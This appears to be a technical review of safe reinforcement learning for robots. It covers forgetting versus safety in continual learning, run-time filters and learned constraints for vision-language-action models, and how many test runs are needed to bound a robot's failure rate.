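Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define the full problem. A robot faces a sequence of tasks, which may differ in how the robot moves, what earns reward, what counts as a cost and how much cost is allowed. On the current task τ, training looks for the policy that solves

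$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r^{\tau}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r^{\kappa}(\pi) \ge J_r^{\kappa}(\pi_{\kappa}) - \epsilon, \qquad J_c^{\kappa}(\pi)\le d^{\kappa},\quad J_c^{\tau}(\pi)\le d^{\tau}$$

for every earlier task κ, where π_κ is the best policy found when the robot trained on that task. The robot should do as well as possible now, lose at most ε of its reward on any earlier task, and stay within the cost limit on all of them.

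Sometimes no policy can respect the limits in new conditions and still earn as much reward in the old ones. If the robot at the wall can't tell good brakes (2 m/s²) from worn ones (1 m/s²), it must always keep to the speed that is safe for worn brakes, so it earns less reward than it used to with good ones. The conflict disappears if the policy can tell which condition it is in.

### Robots that lose and regain legs

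Coursey and colleagues built three simulated benchmarks:

- **Cheetah:** a running robot with one front and one back leg earns reward for speed. Each step above 3.21 m/s costs 1.
- **Ant:** a four-legged robot has a similar task, with a limit of 2.62 m/s.
- **Arm:** a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is its tilt in degrees, up to 90 if it lies flat.

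The cheetah and the ant go through eight phases of a million steps each: intact, no back legs, intact, no front legs, no back legs, intact, no front legs, intact. The arm spends two million steps on each task.

The researchers compared eight methods, running each with five random seeds. Four are familiar: PPO, CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. Two aim only to prevent forgetting: PPO with EWC, and experience replay, which mixes old and new data in equal parts. The researchers developed the last two, Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC).

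In the tables, forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a share of the reward gained in training. For the arm, it is calculated from the success rate instead of reward. Cost is the total recorded over a visit, so it can't be compared directly with a per-episode limit.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
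|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| PPO with PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.01 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.01 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |
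| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.01 | 11,209 |

On the cheetah benchmark, Lagrangian PPO reduced the safety cost by 89% and the reward by 25% compared with plain PPO. Safe EWC reduced the cost by 95% and the reward by 22%. Experience replay learned so slowly that it had little to forget, and it ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

The arm was much harder. The table includes the standard deviation of the cost across seeds and tasks.

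| Method | Success | Forgetting | Cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 | 245,724 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 | 92,071 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 | 97,359 |
| PPO with PID | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 | 20,716 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 | 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 | 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 | 251,985 |

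The two Lagrangian methods and Safe EWC almost stopped doing the tasks. The safety limit may explain part of this. Coursey and colleagues set it to 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed tolerable, but the constrained algorithms apply the limit to the tilt summed over an episode. Over 500 steps, that allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees.

### What the two proposed methods give up

Safe EWC combines EWC with a fixed penalty, so the robot learns from r − 5c. This weight works well on the cheetah, where the reward per step is roughly the speed in metres per second, so a step at 4 m/s earns about 4 and loses 5. On the arm, the same weight shows the usual drawback of a fixed penalty. It subtracts 450 per step while the mug lies flat, and the robot can avoid that loss by staying away from the mug, but this also keeps it from the task behind the mug.

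CF-EWC doesn't change the reward. It changes the importance estimate by dividing each recorded action's contribution to Fᵢ by c + 1, where c is the cost of that step. Weights that mattered mainly during unsafe steps get less protection, so later training can change them more easily. An unsafe step on the cheetah has a cost of 1 and counts half as much as a safe one, while a step with the mug flat on the table has a cost of 90 and counts 1/91 as much.

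CF-EWC kept the reward high but hardly reduced the cost on the cheetah, and its cost was higher than plain PPO's on the other two benchmarks. Weaker protection lets unsafe behaviour change, but the training objective contains only reward, so training does not favour safer behaviour.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding five times the cost to the network's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Violations stayed high, and they suggest that the cost term was too weak. But the reported results are identical to those of PPO with EWC. A recorded cost doesn't depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss may have had no effect on training.

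### Do safety and memory really conflict?

Coursey and colleagues conclude that there is a "fundamental tension" between staying safe and not forgetting. The fairest test compares plain PPO with Lagrangian PPO and its PID version, which differ from it only in having a cost limit. On the cheetah, both forgot about as much as plain PPO. On the ant, they forgot slightly less, at about a tenth of the cost. The high forgetting among the safe methods comes mainly from CPO, which uses a different underlying algorithm, TRPO. CPO also learned faster on the ant, so it had more performance to lose.

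An earlier study by the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), has a similar weakness. It reports that PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO but broke the safety limits heavily. However, the two methods differ in their underlying algorithm as well as in their use of EWC.

The low averages on the ant should also be read with caution, because most methods were still improving late in the sequence and gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Compared with the end of its previous period in each condition, Lagrangian PPO's reward was 537 lower when the ant lost its front legs again, 222 higher when it was intact again, and 310 higher when its back legs were missing again. But plain PPO's reward fell by 602 without the front legs, so the safety limit probably didn't cause the forgetting.

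The experiments give much stronger evidence of a conflict between safety and reward. Two of the benchmarks build in this conflict, because going faster earns more reward until it breaks the limit. On the arm, the standard deviations are mostly larger than the average costs, so five seeds are too few to rank the methods reliably.

The arm sometimes lost its safe behaviour. When it switched from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The cost jumped again on the second visit. Safe EWC's cost did not jump, but its arm rarely completed the task and so had fewer chances to tip the mug.

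The setting was lenient, too. The algorithms received a signal when each task changed, whereas gradual brake wear gives none. The limits were also soft, so a burst of violations after each change was penalized rather than treated as a failure.

### Keeping both on a real arm

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a real robot arm could stay safe and retain earlier learning as it adapted. They trained a KUKA arm in a simulator with widely varied conditions to reach four targets without turning its joints too far. The real arm then practised on one target at a time, for 100 episodes each, with a cost limit a tenth as large as in simulation.

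| What the arm optimised | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Reward only, with or without EWC | Sped up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits |
| Reward and safety | Adapted quickly and kept the average cost low, but did worse on the other targets |
| Reward and safety, with EWC | Adapted more slowly, but did better across all four targets than before |

The arm was safer partly because it moved slowly near a target or didn't approach one close to a joint limit. In a harder test that required grasping a box, adaptation with safety and EWC raised the success rate from 20% to 60% and eliminated the recorded safety costs. All the success rates are multiples of 20% over five seeds, so the gain may be two extra grasps. The method assumes that real conditions fall within the range covered in simulation, and it can't detect when they don't.

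### A hard boundary around the weights

A strong enough reward can overcome EWC's penalty. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replace the penalty with a boundary that training cannot cross. Their program works in three steps:

1. It lists every state of the old task in which some action is unsafe.
2. It computes a range for each weight such that, as long as all weights stay within their ranges, the policy's most likely action is safe in every listed state.
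3. It trains on the new task and, after each update, moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge.

The second step uses a simple test. Suppose at most M actions are safe in a state and their combined probability is above M/(M + 1). Then at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1). The most likely action must therefore be safe.

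One test of SafeAdapt used Frozen Lake, a small grid in which a character must reach a goal without falling into holes. After training on a new layout, a policy without protection completed 10% of its runs on the old layout safely, compared with 60% for EWC and 100% for SafeAdapt. All three earned the full reward on the new layout. On larger grids, SafeAdapt's reward on the new layout dropped somewhat.

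Adaptation can also preserve safety while reducing skill. In a second game, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The guarantee covers only the old task, and it requires a finite list of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have. The list can also go out of date. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, recommends checking old safety labels against the robot's current dynamics and sensors.

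### Recognising a change instead of retraining

A robot can avoid forgetting entirely if its policy's weights stay fixed after training. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes separate expert policies for an intact robot and for three patterns of leg failure, tested in simulation and on hardware. Learning one gait can't overwrite another, but engineers have to choose the failures in advance. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a single policy trained to handle sudden motor failures. The researchers tested it on a real 68-kilogram four-legged robot whose sensors do not report the fault directly.

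Other methods estimate the change from the robot's recent motion. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state as

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions gᵢ are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes. While the robot moves, the program finds the coefficients bᵢ that best fit its recent motion. For the robot at the wall, the coefficients would reflect the strength of the brakes. The policy receives them as inputs, and a safety filter uses the prediction to reject actions that would bring the robot too close to danger. The filter's margin grows when recent predictions have been poor.

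In simulation, gravity, friction, mass and two other properties varied between 0.3 and 1.7 during training. The hardest tests added obstacles and used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The method kept violations low and rewards competitive, even though the competing algorithms received the true values of these properties.

The filter guarantees less safety than these results show. If a safe action always exists and prediction errors exceed their margin at most 2% of the time, then at most 2% of steps are unsafe on average, or up to 20 in a 1,000-step episode. The filter also usually checks only one or two steps ahead, which is not enough for a robot that needs longer to stop.

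Meta-learning trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with little experience. The most recent of these studies, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, makes safety depend on what the robot knows as well as where it is. Let x be the physical state and b the robot's belief, the probability it gives to each possible task. The highest probability of staying safe forever after action a is

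$$Q(x,b,a) = g(x)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\,Q(x',b',a')\Big]$$

where g(x) is 1 in an acceptable state and 0 in an unsafe one, and x′ and b′ are the next state and the updated belief. Suppose the robot at the wall is driving at 1.2 m/s with 0.5 metres of clearance, and thinks good and worn brakes equally likely. Full braking takes 0.36 metres with good brakes and 0.72 with worn ones, so its chance of staying safe is 50%. If an earlier test stop had shown that the brakes were good, the chance would be 100%. The formula therefore favours testing the brakes while there is still plenty of room.

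On two benchmarks with a simulated cheetah and three seeds, the method had almost no violations and competitive reward, while a Lagrangian version of an existing meta-learning algorithm had clearly more violations. But only the direction or target speed changed between tasks. The robot's body and the speed limit stayed the same, so the experiments didn't test the case in which safety depends on an unknown change. Li and colleagues also assume that each new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and stays fixed for a whole episode, which excludes brakes that fail halfway through a run.

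*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a safety guarantee that covers the adaptation period. In simulation, the program learns good policies for a range of tasks, plus one policy that is safe on all of them with some margin. On a new task, the robot starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in better ones. With high probability, every policy it uses stays within the safety limit on average.

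The amount of practice needed depends on how varied the tasks are, not on the number of states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that this amount is close to the minimum possible. Earlier work by Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bounded violations only on average across tasks, which allows a large violation on any one task.

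The newer guarantee depends on finding a policy that is safe for the whole family of tasks. For example, a robot driving towards a wall at 1 m/s can stop safely from 0.5 metres away if its brakes can slow it by at least 1 m/s². If the family includes complete brake failure, no policy that drives towards the wall is safe for every task. Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method only in a grid world.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks outside the training range. The policy takes the history of its actions, rewards and costs as input, and adapts as this history grows, without changing its weights. Training penalises only the episodes whose expected cost exceeds the budget, so a safe later episode can't make up for a dangerous early one. In tests with goals and obstacles in unfamiliar places, reward rose and cost fell as the history grew.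 The first episodes after a change are therefore the riskiest, because the robot has the least information about its new conditions.

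## Can safety limits be added or changed after training?

People may also change the limits while the robot and the task stay the same. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has learned to open a kitchen drawer. If someone leaves a wine glass beside the drawer after training, the arm must still open the drawer, but without touching the glass.

A penalty shapes a policy only when something triggers it during training, and training never penalized the arm for touching a glass in that place. Even if the camera shows the glass, the policy hasn't learned to avoid it. Engineers could train the arm to avoid glassware in general, which would help if this glass resembled the ones in training. But they can't anticipate every object, and a rule against touching glasses would be wrong when someone asks the robot to put the glass away.

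Engineers can train a safety limit into the policy or apply it at run time by correcting the policy's output. A learned limit needs no extra equipment during operation, but changing it usually requires more training. Engineers can change a run-time limit in seconds, but the policy may perform poorly when its output is corrected in ways it never encountered in training.

### Vision-language-action models

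This choice matters most for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate", and output movements. Developers train them on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, so one model can pick up objects, open drawers and fold clothes.

Retraining such a model for one household's wine glass is impractical and could cause forgetting in other tasks. Gao and colleagues' survey *Physical AI* adds that new weights need validation before release to a robot.

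### SafeVLA: limits learned in simulation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA under a cost limit. They started with a policy that had learned household tasks by imitating demonstrations in simulation, then trained it further with a Lagrange multiplier. The simulator drew on 150,000 indoor scenes, in which the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The cost rose by 1 for each of these events:

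- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but no longer had in view
- disturbing fragile objects near the target
- dislodging a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The budget was a fifth of the cost the same starting policy reached when trained only for task success. The table gives success rates and average costs per episode.

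| Task | Starting policy | Trained for success only | Trained with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0% / 13.5 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0% / 10.3 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 14.0% / 14.0 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA had 84% fewer unsafe events in total across the three tasks than the policy trained only for success, and its average success rate was about three percentage points higher. But the limit was still soft, and on the hardest task the robot averaged eight unsafe events per attempt and failed more than a third of the time.

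*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a run-time method on SafeVLA's trained policies, warns that a low cost may only mean that an episode ended before the robot reached its goal. SafeVLA's higher success rates rule this out as the main explanation for the table's results, but it may partly explain another result. When Zhang and colleagues set nearly impossible tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained only for success. But SafeVLA often stopped moving after a limited search, which also reduces the chance of a collision.

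When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without the specially designed hazards, its safety cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%. The robot evidently had to encounter hazards in training to learn to avoid them.

They also changed the lighting, the colours of walls and floors, and the materials of objects. On the finding task, each kind of change raised the safety cost to between 2.5 and 3.2, which was above the limit of about 2.3 but far below the 12.4 of the policy trained only for success.

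The third test is the closest to the wine glass example. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to suggest new safety rules from recordings of unsafe behaviour. The rules covered electrical appliances, erratic movement, doors, falling objects and walls. SafeVLA had a total cost of 0.53 under these rules, compared with 11.1 for the policy trained for success only. However, at least 95% of the violations of each new rule were also violations of one of the original five. The robot had therefore already trained against nearly everything the new rules prohibited, so the test gives little evidence about a truly new limit.

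None of the five hazards involves people, so the experiments do not test whether the robot would keep clear of a hand or a child. All events also have the same weight, whether the robot nudges a cup or knocks down a knife, and that weight does not depend on the instruction. Zhang and colleagues list both simplifications as limitations.

They ran the pick-up policy on a real robot with two arms. The policy received object positions that other software had estimated from the camera, rather than raw images. They report that the robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, and they provide videos but no success rates or violation counts.

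To avoid the usual drawbacks of a Lagrange multiplier, the method in *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to estimate from images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises reward where it can and focuses on recovery near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. However, the limits are still part of the weights, so adding a limit requires new training.

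### A filter for a robot's joints

*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, from July 2026, argues for keeping safety limits out of training because learned limits hamper exploration, require retraining when they change, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. It instead adds a filter to a trained policy. At every control step, the filter searches for the joint accelerations that change the policy's command least while satisfying barrier rules on joint position, speed, torque and collisions between the robot's own parts.

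The researchers tried the filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm, using a publicly available policy trained without safety limits. In normal use, they found no measurable difference in the arm's movements with the filter on. When the arm started from an unfamiliar posture, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filter kept the joint within its range.

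A Unitree H1 humanoid was a harder test because the mass in its official computer model was off by more than 8 kilograms. The researchers corrected most of the error by hand, and the filter estimated the remaining disturbances while the robot walked. They compared two versions of the filter, one that stays close to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques would produce. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

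| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torques | Filter, closest accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version removed 92% of the violations. Nearly all of those removed were torque violations, even though the walking policy had already been trained to stay within the same torque limits. This is strong evidence that a policy can exceed limits it was trained to respect when it runs on real hardware, and that a filter can then enforce them.

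The speed limit was new to the policy, and the filter was much worse at enforcing it. On the real robot, one version of the filter reduced violations by about a quarter, while the other produced more violations than the policy alone. In simulation, where the model was accurate, both versions eliminated every violation. The researchers suspect that the disturbance estimate on the real robot lagged when a foot hit the ground. A limit added after training is therefore reliable only if the model and measurements used to enforce it are accurate.

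The filter also doesn't keep the humanoid upright, because none of its rules cover balance. In simulated walking at a high commanded speed, runs without the filter ended in a joint or collision violation after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, every run ended in a fall after about 3 seconds. On uneven ground, the limits sometimes conflicted, so no acceleration could satisfy them all. The program then either damped the joints or returned control to the original policy with a cap on torque, and the formal guarantee no longer held in either case.

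### Showing a robot what to avoid

A speed limit is easy to express as a number, but a rule against sweeping anything into one corner of a table is harder. A user can instead photograph the result to avoid, and Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built a filter that takes such a photograph as input.

The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. A second network scores how similar two situations are in ways that matter for safety, such as where objects are. A situation counts as forbidden if it is similar enough to the user's photograph, and engineers use labelled examples to set the threshold. The filter then applies reachability analysis to these forbidden situations.

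The photograph of the forbidden result can change without retraining because the filter was trained with many different ones. The program picked random images from the world model's data and treated each as the forbidden result.

Agrawal and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that moved at a constant speed and could only steer. They started it from 250 states from which it could still stay safe. The filter's backup policy kept the car out of the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter built for one fixed area. Making the filter adjustable did not reduce safety in this test, but both filters failed in more than 7% of runs. Without the similarity network, the adjustable filter's share of safe runs fell to 83.6%.

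A person steered a real Franka arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards areas marked as forbidden using photographs. The chocolates came too close to these areas in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The filter also detected a forbidden area between two others, while three separate filters with fixed areas all missed it.

The method works only for images like those in the world model's training data. If a wine glass never appeared in that data, a photograph of a broken one would not help. A person controlled the arm in the hardware test, so the test also does not show how well a learned policy would continue its task after the filter intervened.

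### Why the nearest permitted action can ruin the task

Most filters make the smallest change that satisfies the limit, a step called projection. Suppose the drawer arm's planned path would brush the wine glass, and the nearest permitted path runs 3 centimetres further left. The arm now misses the glass, but its gripper also ends up 3 centimetres to the left of the handle and fails to grasp it. A path from above would clear the glass and still reach the handle, but projection wouldn't produce it, because it is further from the original path.

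The theorem that a perfect filter need not lower the final reward assumes that the policy trains with the filter in place, so it doesn't apply to limits added after training. For such limits, Bhattacharya and colleagues look for permitted actions that the unmodified policy might well have chosen. These actions retain what the policy learned about handles and smooth motion.

The method applies to flow-matching policies, which include many recent VLAs. Such a policy starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of movements. Different noise gives different sequences, so the same policy may reach for the handle from the left, the right or above.

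One simple method is to keep drawing action sequences from the policy until one is permitted. The result is always plausible, but the wait can be very long if permitted sequences are rare. Another method, gradient guidance, steers the sequence away from obstacles while it is still partly noise, using the policy's current estimate of the finished movement. If the policy could still pass an obstacle on either side, that estimate can be an average of the two paths that runs straight through the obstacle.

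CS-Pi combines repeated drawing with projection:

1. The policy generates a sequence of movements.
2. If the sequence is permitted, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the program finds the nearest permitted sequence and measures the distance δ between the two.
4. It mixes noise into that permitted sequence, and the policy turns the mixture into a new sequence. The program then returns to step 2.

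The mixture is

$$a_{\text{mixed}} = n\,a_{\text{permitted}} + (1-n)\,\varepsilon, \qquad n = \frac{k}{k+\delta}$$

where ε is random noise and k is a constant that engineers choose. If the correction was small, with δ a tenth of k, noise makes up 9% of the mixture and the new sequence will resemble the corrected one. If δ equals k, noise makes up half, which gives the policy a chance to switch to a different approach. After a set number of rounds, the program gives up and uses the nearest permitted sequence.

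Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this on a simulated Franka arm that had to move a small cube from a shelf to a table, with added obstacles that were not there in training. The results cover 150 tasks.

| Method | Completed without collision | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Redraw up to 100 times | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
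| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% |

Gradient guidance had the fewest collisions but reached the goal less than half as often as the uncorrected policy, because it tended to push the arm away from the cube as well as from the obstacles. Projection had the same problem to a lesser degree. CS-Pi needed 13% more runs of the network than projection, while redrawing needed about 36 times as many.

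A real Franka arm running π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, then had to put an apple on a plate without hitting nearby objects. CS-Pi completed 55% of its 20 attempts safely, compared with 40% for projection and 10% for the uncorrected policy. CS-Pi beat projection by only three attempts, so the simulation is much stronger evidence that CS-Pi is better. CS-Pi took 0.14 seconds per step, about twice as long as the uncorrected policy.

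For the wine glass, the main weakness is perception. On the real arm, the program estimated the obstacles' positions from camera images only once, at the start of each attempt. If someone then moved the glass, the arm would avoid where it used to be. CS-Pi also checks only a short sequence at a time, so it can choose a movement that is safe now but leaves no safe way to continue.

### Training the policy to expect corrections

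If engineers know what kind of correction a policy will meet, they can include it in training. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, do this for flow-matching policies. Such a policy turns noise into movement in a series of small updates, and ActSafeGuard shortens any update that would cross a limit:

$$\Delta = s\,d, \qquad s = \min(1,\alpha)$$

Here d is the proposed update, and α is the fraction of it that would bring the sequence to the nearest limit. If the starting noise is within the limits, the sequence stays within them after every update. The same rule applies during training and when the robot is in use.

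Ma and colleagues first tested whether training on safe demonstrations alone would keep a robot within its joint limits. They set each joint's limits to the extremes found in the demonstrations, so all the training data fell within them. The trained policies still often broke the position limits. Only 51% of steps were within these limits for the model π0.5, and 23% for another model, Fast-WAM.

They then compared ways of enforcing the limits in four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The table shows the average success rate for each method. All the methods except the first kept every step within the limits.

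| Method | π0.5, position limits | π0.5, position and speed limits | Fast-WAM, position limits | Fast-WAM, position and speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Projection at run time | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| Clipping at run time | 77.3% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

Run-time correction did little harm to π0.5's performance, even though the policy had never trained with it. Projection lowered Fast-WAM's score by about seven points. These losses are much smaller than in CS-Pi's shelf experiment, probably because the demonstrations had shown how to do every task within the limits. An obstacle that blocks the usual route is much harder for the policy to handle.

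One experiment kept the shortening rule but treated s as a fixed number during training, so training did not account for how a different proposal would have changed the correction. Every step still stayed within the limits. With position limits only, success at placing an empty cup fell from 97% to 95%. With both position and speed limits, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%.

Suppose the right update for two joints is (1, 1), but the policy proposes (2, 1) and the first joint may move by at most 1. The rule halves the whole update to (1, 0.5), so the second joint falls short even though it was well within its own limit. If training takes the rule into account, the policy learns to reduce the first joint's proposed movement and increase the second's, but if training treats the factor of one half as fixed, the policy learns only to increase the second's. This mistake matters more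 with speed limits, which depend on the robot's current position and link each movement to the next.

Despite this collapse, a policy can sometimes work well with a correction it never trained with. On the same shoe task, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time when it trained without any correction and a program clipped its movements afterwards. Training with a wrong estimate of a correction's effect can evidently be worse than training without the correction.

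Ma and colleagues also ran ActSafeGuard on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in all five attempts at each of two tasks, while the unprotected policy failed once. Engineers have to specify the limits by hand, and each policy was trained with the same limits it faced in testing. The experiments therefore don't show whether ActSafeGuard can handle a limit added after training, such as avoiding a wine glass that wasn't there before.

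### Which limits should stay outside training?

Only a run-time method can respond in time to a limit that appears without warning. These methods suit rules that engineers can state exactly and sensors can check, such as a torque limit or a keep-out box around a glass. Correcting the robot's actions doesn't have to reduce task success, because collisions often make the task fail anyway. *VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier filter to the output of a vision-language-action (VLA) model and reports a 59% improvement in obstacle avoidance and a 17% increase in task success.

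Learned limits are more useful than filters for hazards that are hard to define or see. SafeVLA's robot collided less often with objects that had left its view, and a filter could prevent those collisions only if it kept track of where the objects were. A learned limit can also affect how the robot approaches the whole task, whereas a filter may intervene after the good options are gone. The H1 humanoid used both, and its results suggest that the filter is still needed even when the policy has trained with the same limits.

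Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, object that run-time protection needs limits specified in advance or extra sensors, and that the cost of sensing and computing grows with every robot in a fleet. They propose a short extra round of training for a finished policy, which needs no demonstrations or task rewards. For one type of cost c, it aims for the policy

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(a\mid s)\;e^{-\lambda c(s,a)}$$

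where μ is the original policy and λ sets the strength of the limit. Suppose the drawer arm reaches past the glass 80% of the time, at a cost of 1, and comes from above 20% of the time, at no cost. With λ = 3, it would come from above 83% of the time. Like CS-Pi, this favours actions that the original policy already considered reasonable, but the unsafe approach never disappears completely.

Wu and colleagues tighten the limit in stages, because a sudden change can push the policy into situations it has never seen, with no task reward to guide it back. In simulated and real manipulation tasks, they report 31.0% fewer safety violations and 30.7% higher task success on average. After this training, the robot needs no separate measurement of the quantity being limited while it works. Each new limit still requires another round of training, which may be worthwhile for a permanent rule on a production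 line but not for a temporary one, such as avoiding a glass left out overnight.

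## How can anyone show that a learning robot is safe enough to use?

Proofs about learned policies rarely give a useful failure rate for a real robot, so engineers have to measure the rate by running the robot many times. This takes far more runs than most robotics experiments include, and the results apply only to the policy tested.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, the chance is 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a worse robot would rarely do so well. In general, they need

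$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for one robot, at ten seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 11 months |

If engineers allow for one failure during testing, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. If they fix the policy after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. Small hardware trials show little by this standard. The two-armed robot with ActSafeGuard succeeded in all five attempts at each of its tasks, but five successes rule out only failure rates above 45%.

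A failure rate also means little without its unit. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that performs 99% of its movements as intended makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. To show that dangerous mistakes happen less than once in ten years, a single robot would have to work for 30 years without making a dangerous mistake. A hundred identical robots could show this in under four months if none of them made one.

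The formula applies only to independent runs. Suppose a humanoid falls on every polished floor, and one warehouse in 20 has such a floor. Engineers who test in a single warehouse have a 95% chance of seeing no falls, whether they do 300 runs or 30,000. Simulated runs have a similar weakness because they all share the simulator's errors. For example, the H1 humanoid's joint filter eliminated every violation in simulation but not on the real robot.

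### Why a policy update can void the evidence

Each update produces a new policy, and the old test runs don't show how the new policy behaves. Training can also undo safe behaviour the robot learned earlier, as it did for the simulated arm near the coffee mug.

Some evidence does carry over if engineers can limit how much the policy changes. Let δ be the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to the same set of actions. At each step, the two policies can then be matched so that they choose the same action with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Over a run of T steps, they differ at some point with a probability of at most Tδ, so

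$$p_{\text{new}} \;\le\; p_{\text{old}} + T\delta$$

Over a run of 500 steps, a difference of 0.1% per step could raise the failure rate by 50 percentage points. To keep the increase below 1 in 10,000, the difference per step could be at most 1 in 5 million. CPO's usual trust region allows an average difference of up to about 7%. General limits on change are therefore too weak to keep the test results valid, although a boundary around specific states, as in SafeAdapt, can preserve safety in those states.

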